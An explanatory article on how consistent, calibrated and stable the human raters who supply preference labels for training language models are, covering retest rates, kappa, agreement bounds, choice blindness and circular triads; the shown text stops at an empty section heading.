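# Measuring the consistency and drift of human raters who supply preference data

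## How preference labels are made and what can go wrong with a rater

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train and test them partly on people's opinions. Usually a person, called a rater, reads a request and two candidate responses and picks the better one. The recorded choice is a preference label. Developers collect many of these labels and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, that can score any response. They then train the chatbot further to produce responses that score well. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

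A rater may choose differently from one day to the next, two raters may want different things from a response, and a whole team's standards may drift over a year. The tools for measuring this variation come from psychology, educational testing and weather forecasting.

### The comparison task

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's technical report on its chatbot, describes a typical procedure. A rater writes a prompt and sees two responses, sampled from different variants of the model so that they are not too alike. The rater must choose one, following written criteria for helpfulness or, in separate work, for safety. The rater then marks the chosen response as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". Meta collected the labels in weekly batches and ended with about 1.4 million comparisons. Each round used responses from the newest version of the chatbot, because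 a reward model quickly loses accuracy on text unlike the text it was trained on. The responses therefore changed over time, so a shift in the labels may come from drift in the raters or from the change in the responses.

Other developers have raters record preferences differently. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset from NVIDIA, raters chose one of six grades of preference or "neither response is valid", and justified the choice in a sentence or two. In the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert contrasts a five-point scale that has a tie in the middle with an eight-point scale that makes raters favor one response. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had raters rank between four and nine responses at once. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, all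 from one sitting with one prompt. Ouyang and colleagues found these labels so strongly correlated that a reward model overfitted when they shuffled the pairs together as separate data points.

The strength rating is informative. On Meta's helpfulness test set, the helpfulness reward model predicted the rater's choice in 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs and 54.7% of the "negligibly better" ones, where chance is 50%. Raters also seem less consistent on close pairs. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters repeated some of their comparisons after three days. They made the same choice in 73.9% of the pairs they had first rated "much" better and 58.6% of those they had rated "slightly" better, though the second figure is based on only 29 pairs.

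Developers often respond by discarding the close comparisons. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained its next model on only the pairs with the top two grades of preference strength. NVIDIA collected three to five judgements per pair and kept the three that agreed best. This filtering may well be sensible for training, but it removes much of the evidence about the raters, so an agreement rate computed on the remaining data will overstate how much they agreed.

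### The choice probability

A preference label records which response the rater picked, but not how likely they were to pick the other one. The choice probability is the chance that a given rater would pick A over B if asked about the same pair on another occasion. A value of 0.95 means the rater has a stable preference for A. At 0.5 the rater has no stable preference, but the label is still "A" or "B".

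Bradley and Terry published the standard formula for choice probabilities in 1952. It assigns every response a quality score s, and the difference between two scores fixes the probability:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the probability of choosing A is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so scores of 5 and 4 give the same probability as scores of 1 and 0. The gap is the log-odds of choosing A, so a gap of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1.

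The fitted gap does not distinguish inconsistent raters who share a taste from consistent raters whose tastes differ. Ouyang and colleagues interpret the gap as the log-odds that "a human labeler" will prefer one response, meaning any rater from the pool. If 73% of all labels on some kind of pair favour A, the fitted gap is 1, whether every rater picks A 73% of the time or 73% of raters always pick A and the rest always pick B.

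### From labels to a reward model

A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer changed, so that it puts out a single number instead of the next word. For each labelled pair, training computes the loss

loss = −ln P(chosen over rejected)

with the Bradley–Terry probability taken from the model's own two scores. If the rater chose A and the model scores A one point above B, the loss is 0.31. If the rater chose B, the loss is 1.31, and the training step narrows the gap or reverses it. Over many similar pairs that split 73 to 27, the average loss is lowest when the gap is about 1. Noise in the labels therefore stays in the scores, as smaller gaps.

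Meta added a margin to this loss for Llama 2 to encourage a larger gap when the rater chose "significantly better" than when the rater chose "slightly better". This is one of the few uses of the strength rating in training. Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce the scale to a binary signal of chosen and rejected.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. The reward model applies the patterns it learned from the labels, good and bad, to responses that no rater has seen.

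### Where human labels remain in use

Developers in 2026 have two other sources of feedback. A verifiable reward comes from a program that checks the answer, for instance by comparing a math answer with the known result. An AI judge is a language model that supplies preference labels in place of a human rater.

Programs can grade only tasks with a checkable answer, which excludes open-ended helpfulness, as *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) points out. Its developers had one model choose between responses from two others, which gave them labels for 98,327 pairs in Hindi, Telugu, Tamil and Malayalam without human raters. They trained a judge on these labels but acknowledge that they have not validated it against the preferences of human speakers. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) also took its preference labels from a judge model,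 which it treated as the gold standard. *Rufus-Air* (2026) collected no new labels, and what it calls RLHF is training against an existing open reward model.

Human raters are still involved, however. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 30, 2026) says that paid workers help improve the company's models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". It does not give the number of labels or their share of the training signal, and Lambert writes that the balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Cost is one reason to use less human data. Lambert estimates that a small contract for human preference data costs roughly $500,000 over about six weeks, and that much of the data in the early batches will probably be thrown away.

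Researchers also use human choices to measure the accuracy of the AI judges. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), a judge model compares pairs of websites, and its accuracy is the share of its verdicts that match a human's. The researchers ran each comparison twice, with the sides swapped, because such judges show position bias, a tendency to choose a response for where it appears. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) uses preference labels together with the one or two sentences in which people explained them. Businesses also pay for human comparisons. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies his book, Lambert reports that Arena, known for a public site where visitors compare chatbots side by side, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million within about eight months of starting to sell such tests to businesses. Inconsistent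 human labels are still a problem in all these uses, but they now affect the test set instead of the training set.

### Four properties of one rater

Calling a rater "reliable" can refer to at least four properties: repeating one's own choices, agreeing with others, being calibrated, and staying the same over time. As an example, a hypothetical rater, Mara, judges 200 pairs of answers to factual questions. Experts have checked every pair and given it a reference label. The longer answer is better in exactly half of the pairs. Her colleague Tom judges the same pairs, always agrees with the experts, and never changes his mind.

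Suppose a rater named Mara always picks the longer answer. If she sees the same 200 pairs a week later, she will repeat every choice, yet she agrees with another rater, Tom, on only 100 of them. Calibration is the match between a rater's stated confidence and how often the rater is right, so Mara is badly calibrated if she says she is 95% sure each time but is right only half the time. If she decides in April that long answers are padded and picks the shorter one from then on, she has drifted, even though she never contradicts herself within any given month.

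Agreement without much repetition is possible too. Let Mara lean towards Tom's choice on every pair with a choice probability of 0.75. She then matches him on 75% of the pairs. Two of her own judgements match when both go Tom's way or both go against him, which happens with probability 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%. She agrees with Tom more often than she agrees with herself! She might still claim to be 95% sure, and her lean in January is no guarantee of the same lean in June. (There is a limit here, because a rater who tosses coins will match nobody on more than about half of the pairs, and so some ability to repeat oneself is needed for agreement above chance.)

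A rater can be well calibrated even if her labels are worthless or her judgements change over time. If Mara tosses a coin for each pair and reports that she is 50% sure, her confidence matches her accuracy, but her labels are random. If she then studies the subject, starts to report 90% and is right 90% of the time, she has been calibrated throughout, though her judgements have changed a great deal.

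Drift is a change in a rater's choice probabilities, and individual answers can change without it. If a rater tosses a coin for every pair and claims to be 90% sure of each answer, her choice probability is 0.5 on every pair in both January and June. About half of her answers will differ between the two months, even though she has not drifted.

A rater can be consistent and still be wrong. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems from Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, so its readings are consistent but inaccurate. If Mara and Tom both always picked the longer answer, they would repeat themselves perfectly, agree perfectly and never drift, but they would be wrong on half of the pairs. The chapter adds that reliability analysis cannot detect systematic bias, because a bias that everyone shares produces no disagreement.

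Many things could lead raters to make the same error. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists idiosyncratic priors, limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) adds missing expertise. For example, whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice may depend on medicine and law that raters don't know, so they can all agree and still be wrong.

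### One judgement and no answer key

If a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, anyone can check whether it rained on about seventy of them. The result doesn't depend on the opinion of that forecaster or any other. Statisticians can turn such a record into a score that rewards honest probabilities.

A rater says that A is better than B, perhaps with 70% confidence, but no later event shows whether the rater was right, and usually nobody asks a second rater. Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 raters but state that they collected only one label for most comparisons, "for cost reasons". Where they compared raters, the agreement rate was 72.6%, so a different rater might have reversed about one label in four, and the data do not show which ones.

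Even datasets with several judgements per pair contain little data on each rater. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports an average of about 75 examples per rater in HelpSteer2, which had roughly 1,000 raters, and 225 per rater in MultiPref, which had 189. If a rater's true agreement with some reference is 75%, an estimate from 75 pairs has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. With 225 pairs, it is still nearly 6. Samples of this size are large enough to identify a rater who clicks at random, but too small to distinguish a good rater from an average one.

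It is also unclear how often a comparison has a correct answer for the rater to miss. AISI's agenda assumes that the quality of a model's output is knowable in theory, even when the rater cannot see it. This is clearly true of code that either runs or fails. Lambert's lecture describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer, as when comparing two poems about a goldfish. Real preference data mix both kinds of judgment, often within one pair, where one response is more accurate and the other has a better tone. Both responses may also be wrong, in which case the preferred one is only the less bad of the two.

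For the poems, a rater can be "right" only by matching an expert, a majority of other raters, or their own choice on another day. What a calibration score measures depends on which of these is used. For example, a rater with unusual but steady taste who is always 95% sure looks overconfident when scored against the majority, but roughly well calibrated when scored against their own later choices.

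## Whether a rater repeats a choice, and how that bounds agreement

The simplest test of a rater is to ask the same question again, which requires no expert or second rater. A project manager slips some old pairs back into the rater's queue. The retest rate is the share of those pairs on which the rater makes the same choice as before.

### The retest rate

Let p be the rater's choice probability for response A on some pair. The rater can repeat a choice in two ways, by picking A twice or by picking B twice. If the second choice does not depend on the first, the chance of a repeat is

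retest rate for one pair = p² + (1 − p)²

A rater who always picks A repeats every choice, and a rater who tosses a coin repeats half of them on average. If a rater picks A with probability p, the retest rate rises slowly at first as p increases from 0.5, reaching 52% at p = 0.6, 58% at 0.7, 68% at 0.8 and 82% at 0.9. The retest rate over a set of pairs is the average of the rates for each pair.

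Very different raters can have the same average retest rate. Suppose Mara is certain on half of the pairs and guesses on the rest. She repeats every choice she is certain of and half of her guesses, so her retest rate is 75%. Lena has a favourite in every pair and picks it with a probability of about 0.85. Her retest rate is 0.85² + 0.15², which is also about 75%.

Half of Mara's labels are reliable and the other half contain no information, so it is useful to find out which pairs she guesses on. All of Lena's labels are slightly unreliable, and a majority over several showings of a pair would recover her favourite. A single label from Lena already matches her favourite 85% of the time. A retest compares two noisy answers, so a retest rate of 75% doesn't mean that a quarter of the labels are mistakes.

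Showing each pair a third time does not distinguish Mara from Lena, because all three answers match on 62.5% of the pairs for both of them. A fourth showing helps, since Mara's answers then split two against two on 19% of the pairs and Lena's on 9%. Few projects would pay for a fourth showing, and it is cheaper to ask raters how strong each preference is and compute a retest rate for each level of strength.

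*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did this in the three-day retest described earlier. Raters couldn't see their earlier choices, and they preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68.0%). If every pair had the same choice probability, p would be 0.8. The repeat rates for "much" and "slightly" better correspond to p of about 0.85 and 0.71, which suggests that raters know to some extent which of their choices are firm. However, the two repeat rates differ by 15 percentage points with a margin of error of about 22, so the difference could be due to chance.

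The scale included "about the same", and a rater who moved to that answer the second time presumably counted as having changed preference, which lowers the 68% repeat rate. But a language model had selected pairs whose responses differed substantially, and raters would probably repeat their choices less often on ordinary pairs.

The same paper reports a model that predicted 72.8% of the "much better" choices, and describes this as approaching the retest rate of 73.9%. The model may have more room to improve than this comparison implies, because an ideal model would predict the rater's favourite in every pair, and a noisy label can match the favourite more often than it matches a second noisy label. If the raters were all like Lena, the ideal model would predict about 85% of the choices. It would predict as few as 73.9% only if they were all like Mara, certain on some pairs and guessing on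 the others.

### Designing the repeats

The formula assumes that the second choice does not depend on the first. A rater who remembers the first answer will tend to repeat it, so a short delay inflates the retest rate. A long delay leaves time for drift, so the retest rate then reflects both random variation and lasting change. Studies use no standard interval, and some repeat the comparison later in the same session.

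The order of the two responses also affects measured consistency. A rater who always picks the response on the left looks perfectly reliable if the repeats keep the original order, but less consistent than someone choosing at random if the repeats swap the sides. Either kind of repeat is misleading when used alone, but using both reveals the position bias.

A milder bias is harder to detect this way. Take a rater who picks A 90% of the time when it is on the left and 70% of the time when it is on the right. The retest rate averages 70% for repeats in the same order and 66% for swapped ones. The difference is only 4 points, the square of the 20-point effect (0.2² = 0.04), and a project would need thousands of repeats to detect it. Counting how often the rater chooses the left side works better because it uses every label, not only the repeats. With the sides assigned at random, this rater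 chooses left 60% of the time.

The count is harder to interpret if nobody randomised the sides. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) found that raters preferred the first response in 43% of cases and the second in 37%. The same raters also scored the responses one at a time, without seeing them as a pair, and gave the first ones slightly higher scores. Dsouza and Kovatchev concluded that the first responses were a little better.

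Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had eight raters judge how similar two responses were on a scale from 1 to 5. Within the same session, each rater saw three pairs again, with the sides reversed and at least 12 other items in between. They gave the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for similarity of form and 19 for similarity of meaning, and no rating moved by more than one point. These raters seem consistent, but they were judging similarity rather than choosing the response they preferred, and position bias is unlikely to affect similarity ratings much.

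If each rater repeats a different selection of pairs, a rater who happens to draw easy ones will look steadier than the rest. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a test of how household robots should behave in social situations, avoids this problem by repeating the same 20 scenarios, drawn from a set of 1,800, unchanged for every rater. Its developers then gave steadier raters more weight in the combined results.

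That weighting makes sense if unsteady answers come from carelessness. It fails for a rater who follows a bad rule faithfully, such as always picking the longer answer, since this rater would get the highest weight of all. Twenty repeats are also few. For a simple choice between two options and a true retest rate of 75%, the margin of error is about 19 points. (Each robot scenario contains several possible actions, so the estimates there should be somewhat better than that.)

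*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) examines using repeats to supervise and pay raters. It compares checking a rater's labels against an expert's with checking them against the rater's own second label, which it calls "self-consistency monitoring". Using the rater's own label removes differences of taste from the check, but assumes that a committed rater will be consistent over time. On a close pair, even a careful rater may have a choice probability near 0.5 and so fail the check. Paying for repeats could also encourage raters to adopt a simple rule that is easy to apply twice.

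### Unstable scores and missing preferences

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a rater who fails to repeat a choice sometimes has no preference to report. This section has so far assumed that such a rater has a preference and reports it with some noise. The paper draws on decades of survey research, beginning with Converse's 1964 finding that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. The distinction matters in practice because when the researchers dropped the least consistent raters from their data, some majority verdicts on harmfulness reversed.

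Their taxonomy has four categories:

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view and responds only because the task requires it. Ghafouri and colleagues would discard such answers or give them less weight.
- A constructed preference is a view that the rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out at that moment. They would improve the way the question is put and interpret the answers with caution.
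- A measurement artifact comes from a failure of the task, such as a rater who did not read the response. They would repair the task or screen the raters.
- A genuine preference reflects the rater's own values or tastes, though it may still be unsettled. They would use it for training.

They propose to tell the categories apart by varying how raters see the item. Inconsistent choices when the same item is repeated suggest a non-attitude, and sensitivity to an equivalent rewording suggests a constructed preference. Sensitivity to the order of presentation suggests that the rater is settling for the first acceptable answer. None of these checks detects raters who understand the criteria differently. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and both can apply their own meaning with perfect consistency.

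One could object that a choice probability already describes all this, with a non-attitude as the case where p is 0.5. Ghafouri and colleagues partly agree. They regard picking A over B in 75% of contexts as a weak preference that can be defensible to train on. But they argue that a choice probability does not show whether the variation comes from legitimate considerations or from things like surface wording, which a reward model should not learn.

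Their evidence comes from two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms they scored how harmful a prompt was. Both use scales of about 100 points, so the results are about scores, not choices between two responses. A rater can give a response 80 one day and 60 the next and still prefer it to the other response on both days. The researchers looked for items with similar prompts that the same person had rated, and they counted a gap of 15 points or more between the scores as an inconsistency.

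For PRISM, they report that 136 of 683 pairs of items were inconsistent, a pooled rate of 20%, and that the median rater was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs. The median seems to come from a much larger pool, listed in an appendix, of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, of which 54.9% were inconsistent. The two figures could also differ within one pool if a few steady raters supplied most of the pairs, because a pooled rate counts every pair once and a median counts every rater once, but the larger pool is probably the simpler explanation. The reported average gap of 23.7 points does not fit the smaller pool well either. The 136 inconsistent pairs would have to differ by about 59 points on average to produce it, but the 44 of them that the researchers examined most closely differ by 35.

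Neither figure is a retest rate, because the researchers matched items by prompt and the two responses could be quite different. Of the 136 inconsistent cases, only 65 involved identical responses, and only 44 of those also came from the same model. A rater who gives different scores to different answers is doing the job properly. The rate of inconsistency also hardly changes with prompt similarity, from 54.0% at the loosest threshold to 54.8% for identical prompts. If unsteady raters caused most of the inconsistencies, the rate should fall as the items become more alike. Differences between the responses probably account for many of the inconsistencies.

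The 44 exact repeats are more convincing as examples than as evidence of how common non-attitudes are. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. However, they had selected all 44 because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so non-attitudes make up 57% of these inconsistent cases but an unknown share of all ratings. The classification also depends heavily on the content. The researchers classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes because they could think of no reason to have a view about such exchanges. They acknowledge that other people might classify borderline cases differently.

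In PluriHarms, 240 of 673 observations (36%) showed a gap of 15 points or more. The observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and for four of those pairs the researchers expected one prompt to get a higher score. About 106 of the 240 gaps went in the expected direction, by the definitions in their appendix.

The other three pairs are a better test because each made the same request in different words. In 16.7% of the observations, the two scores differed by more than 30 points. The share ranged from 5% for questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives to 24% for requests to bypass a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One rater scored the two reactor requests 100 and 0. The average score for the second wording was also 15 points lower, so the raters as a group responded to the wording. This is more consistent with constructed preferences than with random noise.

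### Kappa

Comparing two different raters raises a further problem, because two people who click at random will still agree on about half of the pairs. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (agreement rate − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each kept their overall proportions of answers but gave them at random. If each rater picks the left response half of the time, chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, so an agreement rate of 70% gives a kappa of 0.20/0.50, or 0.40. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

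Kappa depends strongly on how often raters give each answer (the base rates). In an extreme case from *PairPref* (2026), a test of how chatbots use what they remember about a person, two raters checked whether each of 200 pairs of situations made a properly controlled comparison. One accepted all 200 pairs and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but chance agreement was also 99.5%, so kappa was exactly 0. The raters judged almost no pairs faulty, so there is no evidence on whether they would recognise the same faults.

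This problem largely disappears when raters choose between two responses on randomly assigned sides. Chance agreement is then close to 50%, so kappa is about twice the agreement rate minus 1. Allowing ties changes chance agreement, which is about 36% with the proportions that Dsouza and Kovatchev report (43% for the first response, 37% for the second and 20% for neither). Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha also correct for chance agreement, and they can be used with more than two raters.

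Kappa can also compare a rater's answers with their own earlier ones. Machine translation researchers did this long before chatbots. At WMT, an annual conference with a competition between translation systems, raters ranked the systems' outputs, and some raters received the same items twice. The organisers published kappas within and between raters. Raters generally agreed with themselves more than with other people, but their self-agreement was far from perfect.

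### How repeatability limits agreement

Raters who do not reliably repeat their own choices will also disagree with other people, even if everyone has the same taste. The retest rates show how much disagreement this inconsistency can explain.

A rater's lean on a pair is d = 2p − 1, where p is the probability that the rater chooses A. It runs from −1 for always choosing B to +1 for always choosing A, and it is 0 when the rater is equally likely to choose either. The chance that a rater repeats a choice is (1 + d²)/2, and the chance that two raters agree is (1 + d₁d₂)/2. Both formulas assume that choices are independent given the leans.

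Next, average over all the pairs. A standard result, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, says that the average of d₁d₂ cannot exceed the square root of the average of d₁² times the average of d₂². In terms of the measured rates, this means

agreement − ½ ≤ √[(retest₁ − ½) × (retest₂ − ½)]

The right-hand side is the geometric mean of the two raters' retest rates above one half.

Suppose two raters each have a retest rate of 82% and agree with each other on 70% of the pairs. If they had identical leans, they would agree on 82% of the pairs despite their noise. Their agreement therefore exceeds one half by 0.20, compared with a limit of 0.32. The ratio of the two is 0.625, well below 1, so noise does not explain all the disagreement, and some of it must come from a difference in what the raters prefer. For example, if both pick their favourite 90% of the time on every pair, they have the same favourite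 in 81% of the pairs and opposite favourites in 19%.

By contrast, in the example where Mara agreed with the expert-like Tom on 75% of the pairs, she repeated only 62.5% of her own choices. Tom's retest rate is 100%, so the limit on their agreement is ½ + √(0.5 × 0.125), which is exactly 75%. Their agreement is at this limit, so all of the disagreement comes from Mara's noise, and several judgements per pair would remove most of it. More judgements from the two raters with 82% would only show more clearly that they disagree.

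The limit also puts a lower bound on the retest rate when no rater judged the same pair twice, because the agreement rate averaged over a pool of raters cannot exceed their average retest rate. The raters for InstructGPT agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, so under the same assumptions their average retest rate on those comparisons must have been at least 72.6%, and it may have been much higher.

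If raters remember their first answers, the measured retest rates are too high, and the formula overstates how much disagreement comes from differences in taste rather than noise. Drift between the two showings has the opposite effect. Position bias can push agreement above the limit that the retest rates imply. For example, two raters who always pick the left response will agree completely if they see the pairs in the same order, although their retest rate on swapped repeats is zero. Assigning the sides at random for every showing and every rater prevents this, because p then becomes an average over the two orders.

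The study by Qiu and colleagues shows the same pattern in ratings, where the formula does not apply. All 24 repeated ratings of meaning were within one point of the rater's original rating. Ratings by two different raters were within one point of each other only 81.5% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha between raters was 0.33. The raters seem to have had stable but different ideas of what makes two texts similar in meaning. The 24 repeats came from a single session, though, so raters may have remembered their original ratings.

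### Published agreement rates

Two agreement rates from the early years of RLHF have become common reference points. One is the 72.6% for InstructGPT. The other comes from HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations that Anthropic released in 2022. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that researchers and raters agreed on about 63% of comparisons there. The treatment of ties can change the rate considerably. *MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional-support chatbots, cites 2023 work by Zheng and colleagues in which people agreed on about 63% of comparisons when ties counted as a separate answer and 81% when the researchers left ties out.

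Agreement rates can depend heavily on how ties are counted. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared research ideas produced by AI systems. Two people gave the same answer in 44.0% of cases and contradicted each other in 10%. In the remaining 46%, one person apparently saw a tie where the other had a preference. Counting those cases as agreement would raise the reported rate from 44% to 90%.

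Agreement also varies with the subject. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) had three raters judge each of 400 pairs of dialogues about dementia care, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52. For *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive and agreed on 56.0% of pairs, barely above chance (alpha 0.12). The published figures aren't enough to tell whether these people had different tastes or were mostly guessing, since both would produce the same agreement rate. Showing the same people a few dozen pairs twice would have helped to answer this.

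In the persuasion study, a language model matched the human raters' majority choice on 72.0% of pairs, far more often than the humans matched one another. This comparison favors the model because a majority vote averages out some of the noise. A typical person would also match the majority more often than they match another individual. A second, fairer test removes one person from the pool and compares both that person and the model with the people who remain. The model still did at least as well as the person in 84.1% of these comparisons.

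Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that people give better data when they compare two responses than when they score each one separately, although comparison is often said to be more reliable. In their study, 33 computer science students did both tasks on the same material at different times, using 720 pairs from HH-RLHF, and two students judged each pair. When the students chose between responses, with "none" as an option, they agreed on 59% of the pairs, with a weighted kappa of 0.40. Preferences derived from their separate scores agreed slightly less often, on 54% of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.38.

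More surprisingly, a student's choice matched the preference implied by the same student's scores in only 60% of cases, about as often as two students' choices matched each other. Kappa was somewhat higher, at 0.50, because students rarely reversed a preference and more often moved to or from a tie. The task changed as well as the date, so this is not a true retest, but it suggests that changing the format of the question changes the answers nearly as much as changing the rater.

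Dsouza and Kovatchev also report that most pairs that caused strong disagreement in one format did not do so in the other. The overlap was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. They conclude that the difficulty comes more from the design of the task than from the individual pairs. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because with two raters per pair, a strong disagreement is partly chance and may not recur in the other format. About 10% to 13% of the pairs were in dispute in each format, so chance alone would produce an overlap of roughly 0.1. Even if the same pairs were difficult in both formats, this noise could easily reduce the overlap to 0.25.

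For aesthetic judgements, by contrast, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found that raters agreed more closely when they compared two items than when they scored each item alone. The correlation between one rater's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 for comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 for scores. This may be partly because people use a scale differently. Raters' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and some raters gave the highest or lowest score 10% of the time and others 81%. Comparisons remove differences in how harshly raters score, but these raters still differed in how often they declared a tie, from never to 26% of the time.

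The way people read may reveal some of the close calls without any repeated choices. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 HH-RLHF pairs so that raters had to move the mouse over the words to see them. Three people judged each pair. Raters who reread something agreed with the others more often, while long reading times and frequent movement between sections went with less agreement. Many raters skipped the later parts of the responses. These are correlations, and a long reading time could mean a close pair as easily as a confused rater. Still, every label already comes with a reading time, which could help in choosing which pairs to repeat.

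### Whether raters notice that a choice has been changed

Some projects ask raters to explain their choices, partly to check that they have thought about them. An experiment by Wu casts doubt on how reliable this check is. It uses choice blindness, a method psychologists first tried with photographs of faces. People picked the more attractive of two faces, the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph, and most explained why they had chosen it. They noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

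Wu recruited 50 people online and asked each to choose the better response in 20 pairs from HH-RLHF. After some of the choices, a new page showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. On four trials per person, the page showed the response that the person had rejected. The raters objected to 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people never objected. One rater praised the accuracy of a response they had just rejected, although it contained factual errors.

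The 91% is not an error rate for preference labels. The raters made their choices before the swap, and the computer had already recorded the response that they actually picked. An ordinary labelling project would have stored the correct answer. The experiment measures self-monitoring, meaning whether people notice that something is wrong with a choice attributed to them. A rater could choose the same response every time and still fail this test. (Wu separately trained reward models on labels flipped on purpose, but those flips did not come from the human raters.)

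The figure may also overstate how many people were fooled. The page did not show the two responses side by side, and a trial counted as detected only if the rater wrote explicitly that the wrong response was on display. A rater who noticed the swap but didn't mention it would count as having missed it. 40% of the participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine of them described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards although they had never objected during the task. Some of the written reasons fit the original choice better than the response on the screen, which suggests that those raters partly remembered what they had picked.

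The safer conclusion is that a fluent explanation is weak evidence of a firm preference, since raters wrote about as much, in about the same time, when explaining choices they had never made as when explaining their real ones. We would know more about the labels themselves if the raters had judged the swapped pairs again a few days later. In earlier experiments with faces, the manipulation influenced people's later choices. If the same happens with text, raters should repeat their original choices less often on the swapped pairs than on the others.

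## Whether a rater's choices fit together

A rater can repeat every choice and still contradict herself. Suppose she prefers response A to B, B to C, and C to A, and gives the same three answers a week later. Her retest rate is 100%, but no ranking of the three responses, and no set of scores from a reward model, can match all her choices. A rater's preferences are transitive if, whenever she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. Three choices that break this rule form a loop, also called a circular triad.

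Choices can also fit together perfectly without being repeatable. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a procedure that shuffles the items at random and then answers every comparison by the shuffled order. Its answers never form a loop, but a second run would produce an unrelated ranking, so a retest can reveal inconsistency that a test for loops misses.

### Counting the loops

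Kendall and Babington Smith (1940), in *On the method of paired comparisons*, introduced a count for a judge who has compared every item with every other. With n items, and w standing for the number of comparisons that an item wins,

circular triads = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − sum of w(w − 1)/2 over all items

The first term is the number of ways to pick three items. In a triad without a loop, exactly one item beats the other two, and an item with w wins beats both others in w(w − 1)/2 triads. Subtracting these triads leaves the loops. The maximum number of loops is (n³ − n)/24 if n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 if n is even. The coefficient of consistence is 1 minus the number of loops divided by this maximum, so it is 1 for a judge with no loops and 0 for a judge with as many as possible.

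Suppose a rater compares five responses. A beats all the others, B beats C and D, C beats D and E, D beats E, and E beats B. The responses have 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins. Counting the pairs of responses that each one beats gives 6 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 8 triads without a loop. The other two of the ten triads, B–C–E and B–D–E, are loops. Five responses can produce at most 5 loops, so the coefficient is 1 − 2/5, or 0.6.

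A coefficient of 0.6 from five responses is weak evidence of consistency. Three comparisons can come out in eight ways, two of which are loops, so a rater who tosses a coin for each pair makes a loop in a quarter of the triads on average. With five responses, that gives an average of 2.5 loops and a coefficient of 0.5. Of the 1,024 possible sets of ten answers, 480 contain two loops or fewer, so this rater scores 0.6 or better 47% of the time, and she has a 12% chance of producing no loops at all. Her average coefficient falls as the number of responses grows, from 0.75 with three to 0.5 with five and 0.25 with ten, so coefficients from sets of different sizes are not comparable.

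The number of loops is also a poor guide to how many choices went wrong. In the example, reversing the single choice of E over B would remove both loops. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives a more extreme example, in which 102 items are in perfect order and one comparison is reversed. This creates one loop if the two items have a single item between them, and 100 if they are at opposite ends of the order. Slater had already objected, in *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons* (1961), that Kendall and Babington Smith chose triads as their unit only because they were simple and convenient. He proposed counting the fewest choices that must be reversed to get a consistent ranking, which is one in both of the 102-item cases.

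### Loops from noise alone

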